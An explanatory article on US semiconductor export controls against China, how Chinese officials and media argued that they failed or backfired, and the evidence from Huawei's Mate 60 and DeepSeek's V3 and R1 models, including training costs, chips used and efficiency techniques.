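# Chinese claims that US chip controls backfired, from Huawei's Mate 60 to DeepSeek

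## The US chip controls and the people who speak for China about them

Since 2019 the United States has used export controls, which ban certain sales abroad or require a licence for them, to limit China's access to advanced computer chips and the machines and software used to make them. Chinese officials, state media and commentators have argued, most loudly since 2023, that the policy does not work. They have cited a series of Chinese products as evidence, starting with the Mate 60, a phone that the telecoms company Huawei launched in August 2023 with an advanced Chinese-made processor. Later they cited the artificial intelligence (AI) models of a laboratory called DeepSeek, which drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

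This backfire narrative contains two claims. The weaker one is that the controls failed to stop China from advancing. The stronger one is that they backfired, leaving China further ahead than it would have been without them. The usual argument is that they pushed Chinese firms to build what they used to buy. Testing the backfire claim requires knowing where China's industry would be had Washington done nothing, which nobody can observe. The failure claim is harder to check than it looks, because it depends on what US officials wanted the controls to achieve, and they have given more than one answer.

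### What Washington restricted, from 2019 to 2024

The first measure came on 16 May 2019, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that writes the export rules, put Huawei on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The bureau's notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), also named 68 Huawei affiliates outside the United States. It required a licence for every item under US export jurisdiction and set a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would normally refuse. The bureau justified the listing by citing a federal indictment that accused Huawei of breaking US sanctions on Iran. It did not cite China's progress in chips.

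The listing still allowed Huawei's chip subsidiary, HiSilicon, to design a processor with US software and have a foundry (a contract chipmaker) outside the United States produce it on US equipment. To restrict this, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* announced in May 2020 that chips made abroad to Huawei's designs with certain US tools would need a licence if they were going to Huawei. Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, complained that Huawei had stepped up an "indigenization effort" since the listing, though one that still depended on US technology. Huawei could also buy chips that other firms had designed, so in August the Commerce Department (2020) widened the rule to cover foreign chips developed or produced from US software or technology more generally. McDonald's (2023) Associated Press report, *Xi accuses Biden of a 'containment'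 strategy that poses 'unprecedented, severe challenges'*, said the blacklisting had crippled a smartphone brand that was once among the world's biggest. This history is largely why a new Huawei phone could matter so much.

The controls of 7 October 2022 applied to all of China. They restricted its ability both to buy the most powerful computing chips and to make its own, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The manufacturing limits depended on the process node, the label for a generation of chip production. Engineers give it in nanometres, and a smaller number means a more advanced generation, although the number no longer measures any particular part of the chip. Exporters needed a licence to supply any factory in China making logic chips, which do the calculating,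 with modern transistor designs at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. Similar thresholds applied to memory chips. Licence applications faced a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories and a case-by-case review for multinationals' factories in China. The rule also restricted US citizens and companies from helping such factories without a licence.

The node a factory can reach depends heavily on its lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Extreme ultraviolet machines use light of a much shorter wavelength than the older deep ultraviolet machines and can print far finer patterns in one exposure. SMIC, China's leading foundry, could not get the newer machines. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how SMIC managed without them. The technique, multi-patterning, breaks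 a pattern that is too fine for deep ultraviolet light into several simpler ones and exposes them in turn. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading foundry, had used it for its early 7-nanometre chips. The licence rules began to apply at 14 nanometres, but a factory that already owned good deep ultraviolet machines could still make finer chips by this known, if laborious, method.

The limits on computing chips targeted AI. Developers need these chips for training, in which they create a model by running enormous amounts of data through it, and for inference, in which the finished model does work for its users. The processing power used in both stages is called compute. The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the US company whose chips dominate the field, responded with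 the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market that kept most of the processing power but slowed the connections to below the limit. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the think tank CSIS, cites former officials who said the government understood internally by December 2022 that these sales would defeat the purpose of the policy. The government did not change the rule until October 2023. Until then, Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, could legally buy chips close to the best in the world.

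The update of 17 October 2023 mainly closed gaps in the earlier controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) dropped interconnect speed as a criterion and added "performance density", a chip's processing power relative to its size, to prevent further workarounds. Sellers had to notify the government before selling chips just below the threshold. Companies headquartered in China could no longer avoid the licence requirement by ordering controlled chips through a foreign subsidiary. The update also extended the controls to more kinds of manufacturing equipment.

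On 2 December 2024, in the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency, came the broadest package of the series. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) listed new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, among them Chinese toolmakers, chip factories and investment firms. It extended US jurisdiction over equipment made in other countries. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory in layers close to the processor so that data arrives fast enough to keep the processor busy. Without it, buying more AI chips brings much less than it should. (From 2025 on Washington tightened some rules and relaxed others, as chips became something to bargain over.)

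These measures restricted hardware and the tools for making it, but not models that Chinese laboratories had already trained. Several of these laboratories release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained numerical settings so that anyone with enough computing equipment can download and run the models. Foreign engineers can therefore test a Chinese model within days, which they cannot do with a Chinese chip factory.

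### What US officials wanted from the controls

Three weeks before the October 2022 rules, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, set out the thinking behind them in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the United States had for years used a "sliding scale" approach, content to stay a couple of generations ahead. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

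A year later, however, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that the goal had always been to limit Chinese access to chips that could fuel breakthroughs in AI (Axios, *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China*, 2023). She said the controls were "not designed to impair China's economic growth" and that the vast majority of chips would remain unrestricted.

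In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security said the controls were meant to slow China's development of advanced AI with military uses and to impair its development of a home-grown chip industry. In the same announcement Matthew Axelrod, the official in charge of enforcement, went further, saying the new Entity List entries were meant to "stop" Chinese companies from using US technology to produce advanced chips at home. "Trying to hold China back is a fool's errand," Raimondo told the *Wall Street Journal* later that month (Ward and Fitch 2024, *Raimondo*). She said the $53 billion of US subsidies for chipmaking and research mattered more than export controls. Asia Times reported that in the same interview she likened the controls to "speed bumps".

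Each of these aims has to be judged differently. If the aim was to stop China from making advanced chips with US technology, one such chip in volume production shows that the controls failed. If the aim was to slow China down, no single product can show whether they worked, because that depends on how much sooner the product would have come without them. If the aim was to keep a lead, the controls can succeed even while China advances quickly, provided the United States advances faster. The military purpose, which appears in all the announcements from 2022 on, is the hardest to judge from outside, because a phone on sale in Shenzhen shows what a factory can make but very little about what the Chinese armed forces have received.

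The claim that the controls failed is therefore strongest if they were meant to "stop" China, a word US officials used less often than the others. In early 2025, CSIS similarly concluded that controls could at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts. But US officials did much to blur the point themselves. Their statements about sparing China's economy and impairing its advanced chip industry are compatible, but it is not surprising that few people in Beijing tried to reconcile them.

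### Who speaks for China

Foreign reports often attribute a remark to "China" or "Beijing" when it came from a newspaper, a company or a popular blogger. Specialists judge the authority of an official comment by the issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy, a rule that The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) takes from the scholars Alice Miller and Michael Swaine.

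Xi Jinping, who leads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces, is at the top. Everyone below him has to follow the line set in his published words. Ministries come next. A Ministry of Commerce regulation is policy, because companies must obey it. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson's answer at a press briefing is also an official position, but it commits the government to much less, and its tone is often sharp because a sharp tone has few consequences there.

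*People's Daily* is the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, so its editorials carry that body's authority. Commentaries under pen names rank below them, and Swaine calls such pieces "quasi-authoritative", according to The China Project. The best-known pen name, "Zhong Sheng", sounds in Chinese like "voice of China" or "voice of the centre". Some of these commentaries argue that US pressure backfires. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found Zhong Sheng pieces from 2025 that called US tariffs a "boomerang", but arguing that tariffs hurt Americans is not the same as arguing that chip controls helped China. Xinhua, the state news agency, carries Xi's authority when it publishes the official account of one of his speeches, but not when one of its writers comments on a new phone.

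*Global Times* causes the most confusion abroad. It belongs to the *People's Daily* group and writes in a far more combative style, in Chinese and English. Yet the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"* points out that it is a commercial paper that finances itself and has to find its own readers. China Digital Times, a US-based site that follows Chinese media and censorship, notes that foreign outlets often report the paper's provocative editorials as official positions, while critics dismiss them as attention-seeking.

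The *Global Times* cannot issue regulations, approve purchases or instruct negotiators, and it has a commercial reason to write more fiercely than the government acts. Its editorials still matter, though. The Australian Institute of International Affairs adds that the propaganda system has at times used the paper to send deliberately vague signals, whose vagueness lets the government disown them. An editorial declaring the chip controls a failure is good evidence that the party tolerates the argument and that readers like it. To learn whether the leadership believes it, one has to look at what ministries did afterwards.

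The authority of social media accounts linked to state television is harder to judge. The best known is Yuyuan Tantian, which belongs to the state broadcaster and which foreign reporters watch for hints during trade disputes. The broadcaster's rank gives the account some weight, but a post is easier to retract than a ministry statement, so these accounts are best treated as possible signals that need confirming elsewhere.

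Company executives know things that editorial writers do not, such as how many working chips a production line yields, but they also have products to sell and state support to win. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, was unusually well informed but had a stake in the matter when he told Xi in February 2025 that his own earlier worries about China's lack of advanced chips had eased, as CSIS reported.

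Independent commentators and ordinary social media users have no official standing. Their posts are imperfect evidence of public mood, because platforms delete what the authorities dislike and state outlets run some of the largest accounts. *People's Daily* has had more than 150 million followers on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a wave of patriotic posts started with users or with a state account.

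### Xi on containment, March 2023

About six months before the Mate 60 went on sale, Xi Jinping, the highest-ranking of these speakers, made the remark that framed later events. On 6 March 2023 he met business representatives at the annual session of China's main political advisory body. The state broadcaster's account, CCTV's *习近平在看望参加政协会议的民建工商联界委员时强调 正确引导民营经济健康发展高质量发展* (2023), has a headline about guiding private business toward healthy growth. Further down, it reports Xi looking back over the previous five years and saying that Western countries, led by the United States, had carried out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" against China, which had brought unprecedented and severe challenges to the country's development. The English wording of the quotation comes from *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech* (Wong, Zhai and Areddy, 2023), a *Wall Street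 Journal* report.

Xi did not mention chips. But CCTV's text moves straight from the pressure to what China had achieved despite it, including average growth of 5.2 percent a year. Xi then asked capable private firms to do more for self-reliance, the policy of replacing foreign technology with domestic supply.

Chinese diplomats had been using "containment" and "suppression" for some time, and Wong and colleagues recall that at a summit in November 2022 Xi had told Biden that such treatment would "only strengthen the will and boost the morale of the Chinese people". That was already a kind of backfire claim, though about morale rather than technology. But Xi now named the United States in remarks for publication, where he had usually spoken of "certain" countries. Xinhua's English version left the sentence out, which suggests that he was speaking mainly to people in China.

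His reasons are open to argument. Shirley Martey Hargis of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Wong and colleagues that Xi had to either take the blame for China's economic troubles or shift it. That is somewhat plausible, since he was addressing business people who had been hurt by lockdowns and regulatory crackdowns. Shi Yinhong, a professor of international relations in Beijing, told McDonald that the tone was dramatic but the substance was China's long-term stance. They could both be right, since a leader can pick a convenient moment to say something he believes. Ned Price, the US State Department spokesman, rejected the charge, telling reporters in Washington, "This is not about containing China."

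For the argument over chips, the choice of the word "containment" mattered more than the motive. In Chinese official usage, it means a US policy of holding back China's rise as a whole, a much wider aim than any Sullivan or Raimondo had given for the chip rules. Anyone who accepts that description need not ask whether the controls slowed China or preserved a lead, because any visible Chinese advance in a restricted field will count as a defeat for Washington. After March 2023, commentators needed only a product to point to. They got one at the end of August, when Huawei put the Mate 60 on sale.

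## How DeepSeek extended the claim from chips to AI models

Because the Mate 60 had an advanced processor made in China, commentators could cite it as evidence of what Chinese factories could do. The next major example used to argue that the controls had backfired was DeepSeek, an AI laboratory in Hangzhou that makes no chips and trained its best-known models on Nvidia processors. It belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Chinese commentators began citing DeepSeek within days of its success, but they had to change the argument to fit it.

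### What DeepSeek released and what it cost

DeepSeek published V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. R1, released on 20 January 2025, is V3 with additional training to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI, the US maker of ChatGPT, had pioneered this approach a few months earlier. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, judged R1 roughly level with OpenAI's o1 model from September 2024. Both V3 and R1 were open-weight. By 27 January DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value in one day, as CSIS recounts.

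One number did much to cause the alarm. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, a GPU being the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI work. DeepSeek multiplied this by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour and arrived at $5.576 million. Nearly all of that, $5.328 million, was for pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. A cluster of 2,048 chips finished this stage in under two months. Teaching the model to handle longer documents accounted for $238,000, and the final tuning of its behaviour for only $10,000. (CSIS says the figure leaves out this last stage, but DeepSeek's own breakdown includes it.)

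DeepSeek stated that the total excluded earlier research and trial runs. The figure is a hypothetical rental cost for the chips, so it also excludes salaries and what the company paid to buy them. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor consultancy, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers, according to CSIS.

The number itself is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, and estimates about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. V3 therefore followed the scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's size, its data and the computing it needs.

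The editor's note to The China Academy's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025) compared "just $6 million" with the billions that Meta, Google and Microsoft had spent. This was misleading because it set the cost of one training run against the budgets of whole companies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a US competitor, offered a better comparison in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, where he put the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model at a few tens of millions of dollars. On that basis, DeepSeek's final run was several times cheaper, which is a real saving but far less than a factor of hundreds.

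R1 added little to the cost, less than $300,000 at the same rental price. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 512 chips running for about 198 hours on a first version and about 80 more hours on the final one.

### Which chips, and which techniques

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. US officials had not expected Nvidia to adapt to the 2022 rules so soon. CSIS reports that they thought Chinese buyers would have to fall back on the 2017 V100, because designing a new chip for one market normally takes years. But Nvidia builds tiny electrical fuses into its chips to switch off defective parts and still sell the rest. By blowing fuses on finished A100s, it slowed their connections to below the legal limit and had the A800 ready almost at once. The H800 needed only slightly more work. In the year both were legal, Nvidia's sales to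 China exceeded $9 billion, although that includes products with little use in AI.

High-Flyer had also bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any rule restricted them, and DeepSeek used A100s for preparatory work on R1. What other chips DeepSeek had is disputed. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's newer Hopper generation, including at least 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell in China. It said most of the others were H20s, a weaker chip that was still legal in January 2025. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export rules.

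The best evidence that DeepSeek did train V3 on H800s is the model's engineering. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token, which is a word or piece of a word. This design, called mixture of experts, saves a great deal of calculation by dividing much of the model into specialised parts, or experts, and sending each token to only a few of them. But some experts get too much work while others get too little. Engineers usually add a penalty for imbalance during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted each expert's chances of selection, lowering them when the expert was overloaded and raising them when it was idle.

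AI models also need a lot of memory. As a model writes, it keeps a record of every earlier token to refer back to, and this record grows very large with long texts. DeepSeek's "multi-head latent attention" stores a compressed version. The Chinese outlet Waves, in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, put the memory required at 5 to 13 percent of the usual amount. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the more common 16-bit ones but take up half the space. It was the first to show that this works in training a very large model.

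V3's experts are spread across different machines, so data must constantly travel between them, and the H800's main weakness was its slow connections to other chips. DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the work so that each chip keeps calculating while its data is in transit, and wrote custom code to move the data faster. They reported that this hid nearly all of the delay.

R1 relied on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. For each maths or programming problem, the model wrote 16 answers, a program checked them, and training made the better-than-average answers more likely. Comparing answers with one another takes less computing than the standard method. R1-Zero, a preliminary version, went from 15.6 to 77.9 percent correct on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

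DeepSeek's work on traffic between chips most clearly reflects the export controls, since it makes up for the chip-to-chip bandwidth that Nvidia had to reduce. CSIS cites the industry analyst Ben Thompson, who drew the same inference about many of DeepSeek's improvements. But compressing memory or using fewer parameters per token saves money on any chip.

These methods are real, though some Americans suspected in the first week that they were propaganda. US university researchers soon reproduced parts of the results. OpenAI made a more serious complaint, saying it had indications that DeepSeek had improperly "distilled" its models by training on their answers. Early DeepSeek models sometimes identified themselves as ChatGPT. CSIS considers this quite strong evidence, though by 2024 the web contained so much ChatGPT output that a model could have learned this there. If OpenAI was right, DeepSeek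 depended on American models as well as American chips.

### How speakers in China used it

Chen Xi, a commentator on military affairs with no official standing, wrote on the messaging platform WeChat on 29 January that US containment and sanctions in advanced technology had "completely failed", Baptista and Diviggiano reported for Reuters. This was the broadest form of the failure claim, since he was judging containment as a whole and not just the chip rules. Another Chinese commentator compared R1's release to the attack on Pearl Harbor, according to Sun and Zhang (2025), two scholars in Sydney.

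*Global Times* made the stronger claim two months later in its commentary *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025). It appeared on 27 March, the day after Washington added 80 companies, more than 50 of them based in China, to its export control list. The paper wrote that US technological blockades had "repeatedly backfired". It quoted Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, who said blockades would force Chinese companies to speed up their own research. Backfire claims usually rely on this mechanism, but Lü was making a prediction, and the paper did not estimate where Chinese AI would have been without the controls. DeepSeek was also an awkward example of independence because it had used US-designed chips.

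Scholars in state publications were more specific. In *How China Propels Global AI Innovation*, an interview with the overseas edition of *People's Daily*, Yao (2025) said DeepSeek had broken "the logic of computing power monopoly" by achieving high performance with limited computing power. In *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development*, an article in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Wu (2025) credited low-cost training with breaking the blockade on high-end compute. Wu described the method as using software to make up for hardware.

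The most widely read essay came from the Communist Party's propaganda department in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province. The department published it on WeChat on 28 January, during the Lunar New Year holiday, when most official commentators were silent, and it drew more than 100,000 readers. Pekingnology's *Official provincial commentary on DeepSeek* (2025), which translates the essay in full, treats it as the view of the provincial authorities. That gives it more weight than a blogger's post, though it is not a central government statement.

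The department said of the controls that "unilateral containment measures cannot halt China's technological progress". This is the failure claim, and it was plainly correct on the narrow point that progress had not stopped. The essay came close to the backfire claim when it described DeepSeek as finding a different path because it lacked the best hardware, but it did not argue that the ban had left China better off. Much of the text warned against boasting, and it criticised people who called China "light-years ahead" after every success and "decades behind" after every foreign one. It also gave V3's $5.576 million as the cost of R1, a mistake many others made that week.

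Wang Yi, the foreign minister and a member of the party's Politburo, outranked all of these speakers. At his annual press conference on 7 March, a journalist from CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, raised DeepSeek and asked about technological competition with the United States. According to the English transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2025), Wang listed DeepSeek last in a series of achievements that began with the atomic bomb, and complained of "unjustified external suppression" in fields from space science to chip making. He then said, "where there is blockade, there is breakthrough; where there is suppression, there is innovation".

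The sentence can mean that blockades cause breakthroughs, which is the backfire claim, or only that China has managed breakthroughs despite blockades. Wang's next remarks were closer to the second, weaker reading. He said the US policy of "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow range of technologies, could not suppress the spirit of innovation. *China Daily* also chose the weaker reading. The headline of its report, *No blockade, suppression strong enough to stop Chinese innovation, Wang says* (Mo, 2025), was about failure to stop China and did not suggest that the controls had helped. Wang then turned to China's offer to share its technology with developing countries. He announced no change of policy towards the controls, so the speech shows that the story had reached the top of the foreign ministry, but little about what the ministry would do with it.

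### From making chips to needing fewer

Baptista and Diviggiano noticed that the mood closely resembled the one that had greeted the Mate 60 in China in 2023, but the reasoning had changed. The argument from Huawei's phone was that China could make advanced chips itself. DeepSeek could not support that argument, because its Chinese engineers had built V3 using American-designed chips. It seemed to show instead that China needed fewer advanced chips than people had thought.

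The argument from DeepSeek was in some ways more powerful than the one from Huawei's chips. A domestic chip defeats the controls only if factories can produce it in quantity and at a tolerable cost, which outsiders find hard to check. If clever software can replace most of the chips, the controls hardly matter, however well they work. The older argument continued alongside the new one. CSIS quotes the state-owned outlet GlobalVision announcing "DeepSeek and Huawei join forces!" as proof that China could break through US restrictions. But the two arguments are in tension, since a country that needed few advanced chips would have less reason to spend heavily on making its own.

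Foreigners also supplied much more of the evidence. The Zhejiang essay cited Apple's download charts, foreign reports that Silicon Valley was shaken, unnamed American experts who thought US policy absurd, and praise from Jim Fan, a senior scientist at Nvidia. The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. For a *China Daily* article, *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor*, Zhou (2025) asked DeepSeek's own model about the phrase. Because Wall Street seemed to be saying that the controls had failed, Chinese editors no longer had to assert it themselves.

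Share prices were poor evidence for that conclusion. Investors who sold Nvidia shares were betting that AI companies everywhere would need fewer chips, but those companies soon signalled that they would need more. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in 2025, nearly 50 percent more than the year before. Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, also planned huge purchases, and the price of renting H100s from Amazon rose. DeepSeek also stressed computing power in a job advertisement, which CSIS quotes, describing human-level AI as "the violent beauty of model x data x computing power".

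### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

Some American analysts argued more carefully than *Global Times* but agreed with it on the essentials. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (29 January 2025) concluded that "scarcity fosters innovation". A US company with plenty of chips can improve a model by using more of them, so its engineers are under less pressure to avoid waste. Chinese engineers could not do this, so they looked for efficient methods. Once China can also make leading chips, which Brookings regarded as inevitable, it will have both the chips and the better methods. Brookings therefore argued that the controls may have accelerated Chinese AI, provided that DeepSeek's reported costs were accurate. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment also thought DeepSeek's efficiency was probably a knock-on effect of the controls.

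The Diplomat's *DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment* made a more qualified version of the claim. It accepted that the controls had created serious obstacles and might keep the United States ahead at the frontier, but argued that without the controls, Chinese companies might have copied American ones by spending enormous sums on enormous models. Instead they produced cheap models that run on modest hardware, including Chinese chips. Within two months, Chinese internet services, carmakers, schools and government offices were using them. If the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy gains the most from it, the controls could achieve their stated aim and still leave China stronger.

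Amodei replied that DeepSeek's efficiency was roughly what people should have expected. He was not a neutral judge, since his company competes with DeepSeek and he had called for tighter controls a few weeks earlier. He estimated that the cost of training a model of given quality falls about fourfold a year, and the leading US models he was comparing with V3 were about a year old. He also judged V3 to be weaker than those models, which he thought accounted for another factor of about two in training cost. Together, these factors implied that V3 should cost about one-eighth as much to train, and DeepSeek's saving was no larger than that. In his view, the novelty was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving, and the controls were "not the main factor" behind DeepSeek's innovations.

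RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, supports him with evidence from a longer period. Over 12 years, better algorithms had halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months, a roughly 262,000-fold reduction in total. Most of that happened before the chip controls, at companies that were not short of resources. Lin and Heim added that if having less compute produced better ideas, small start-ups would lead the field.

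They also suggested that an abundance of chips, rather than a shortage, might partly explain DeepSeek's efficiency. Finding an efficient design takes many experiments, most of which fail, and experiments use chips. DeepSeek had an unusually large cluster of A100s from before the controls. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS analysis, pointed out that High-Flyer had been obsessed with computing efficiency long before 2022, as a firm that makes money from tiny differences in speed has to be.

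Allen conceded, however, that DeepSeek had concentrated on efficiency, and especially on methods suited to the H800, because that was the most attractive research open to it. This seems right, but it settles less than Brookings thought. The code for moving data between H800s shows that the controls changed what Chinese engineers worked on. The controls may not have made Chinese AI better overall, because engineers who spent months working around a slow connection could not spend that time on other work.

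Even if scarcity did produce new methods, China was not alone in benefiting from them. DeepSeek published its techniques in detail, and US companies began to use them on far larger stocks of chips. Amodei expected all the leading companies to put the savings into more capable models, as they had done before. Companies also need compute after training, to serve users. When millions of people rushed to DeepSeek's app, the service suffered outages and stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought a shortage of computing capacity was far more likely.

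Allen also objected that Chinese companies were already spending nearly as much on data centres as American ones before the controls, and that China might be ahead in AI by now if the controls had never been imposed. That is speculation. His point about supply is firmer. Nvidia chips were scarce worldwide, so every chip China could not buy went to someone else, usually an American company. This matters a great deal if the aim was to keep a lead, because the controls could then help the United States even if they did not slow China at all.

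The remaining argument is that export controls take time to work, because they cannot take back chips that a company already has. DeepSeek bought its A100s before the first rules and could buy H800s because of the gap in those rules, so V3 was a test of the 2022 controls rather than the tighter ones of 2023. RAND argued that if the Commerce Department had acted faster, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which have less than a sixth of the H100's computational performance. This explains V3 well, but the same argument could be used to excuse any Chinese success by saying that the controls have not yet taken full effect. Amodei was more specific, predicting that the most advanced models would need millions of chips by 2026 or 2027 and that the controls would then decide whether China could build them. His prediction can be tested against later models, including DeepSeek's V4, which runs on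 Huawei chips.

Some people who thought the controls would fail did not believe that scarcity helped China. In a reply to Amodei translated in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese AI engineer agreed with him that DeepSeek was no "Chinese AI miracle". The engineer wrote that any team with enough money and skill could have reached the same point by then by following a well-known path. This is a better argument than Chen Xi's that the controls would fail, because it explains why they would struggle to contain AI without assuming that they helped China. It does not support the claim that they backfired.

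### What DeepSeek's founder said about chips

DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was the person best placed to know whether the controls had helped the company. In July 2024, before V3 and R1, he told Waves that DeepSeek had never lacked money and that its real difficulty was the ban on shipping advanced chips to China. He was answering a question about fundraising, not making a political point, and he had no obvious reason to flatter the US government.

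Another answer in the same interview, translated by ChinaTalk, has had less attention but undermines the idea that scarcity breeds efficiency at least as much. Liang estimated that the best Chinese work needed about twice as much computing as the best foreign work because of weaker model design and training methods, and perhaps twice as much again because it made poorer use of data, for a total of four times the computing for the same result. (CSIS gives a similar figure as the penalty for using H800s, but Liang was talking about methods.) By his estimate, almost two years of chip controls had not made Chinese laboratories more efficient than their foreign rivals. DeepSeek then closed much of the gap in a few months, which scarcity alone does not explain, since every Chinese laboratory faced it. Asked where the memory-saving design had come from, Liang said a young researcher had studied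 how such mechanisms evolved and thought of an alternative. He did not mention the chip ban, but he did say that DeepSeek studied new designs to get more out of "limited resources", so there was some pressure to economize.

Chinese outlets did not suppress Liang's remark about chips. They had few other quotations to use, since he had given only two interviews, both to Waves, according to the January 2025 Reuters profile *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. The China Academy republished the 2024 interview in English on 27 January under the title "We're done following". Its introduction celebrated an "Eastern-led revolution" and the $6 million model. The sentence about the embargo appears well down the page, without comment. The Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (2025) chose his view that China's real gap with the United States was in originality. It was also more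 sceptical than many foreign papers. It reported that when journalists had DeepSeek's model write a question for Liang, the model generated one about whether his cost advantage came from cheap chips that High-Flyer had hoarded early on. The magazine thought this question summed up most of the controversy.

Liang's remark that chip bans were his main problem was easy to leave in because it was consistent with the claim that the controls had failed. The Zhejiang essay itself listed the bans among the obstacles that Chinese companies had overcome. But the remark contradicted the claim that the controls had backfired, which requires them to have helped China. Some Chinese experts made similar points in public after R1 appeared. On 13 February, Li Guojie of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told a Chinese outlet that DeepSeek's success did not remove the need for computing power, and that the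 US blockade still kept China from the most advanced chip processes, CSIS reported. Four days later, Liang was among the executives who met Xi Jinping.

Liang does not seem to have changed his mind. *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Zhang's July 2026 report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes minutes of an investor meeting in which Liang attributed every difference between China and the US in talent, models and applications to computing power. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed that the minutes were authentic. According to the minutes, DeepSeek believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading US companies and had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power.

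## Whether the controls did backfire

Liang's complaints about chips count against the claim that the controls backfired. But he speaks for one AI laboratory, and the controls may have affected China's chipmakers differently.

### Telling failure from backfire

Controls can fall short of expectations without backfiring, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country's capability in chips and AI could be measured on a single scale. US officials expect the controls to hold China to 50 by a certain year, but China reaches 60, and newspapers report a surprise. If China would have reached 70 without the controls, they were less effective than officials expected but still left China 10 points lower than it would have been.

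The last number could instead be 55, if without the controls Chinese companies would have kept buying American chips and Chinese chipmakers would have had few customers to learn from. In that case the controls added 5 points and the backfire claim is true. Either way, the public sees a result of 60 where officials expected 50. That 10-point surprise doesn't measure the effect of the controls, which is the difference between the actual result and the result without them, a figure nobody can look up.

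Judging whether the controls failed means comparing a result with one of Washington's several aims, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists. To judge whether they backfired, researchers need an estimate of what would have happened without them. They can estimate this indirectly by comparing sanctioned companies with similar unsanctioned ones, or by looking at years and industries without controls.

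The controls can strengthen Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers while weakening Chinese AI developers by leaving them with worse chips. No single measure combines these two effects, and much of the disagreement comes from people who cite one as though it were the only one.

### What Chinese suppliers have gained

Huawei is the clearest winner. Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, put the company's AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025 and its forecast for 2026 at about $12 billion, based on orders it already had. Most of these orders were for the Ascend 950PR, which went into mass production in March. The buyers include Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), and Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of the chips during the year.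 Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 66 percent in 2024. By spring 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that share was zero and that US policy had "already largely backfired". Huang had an interest in saying so, since his company had lost the sales.

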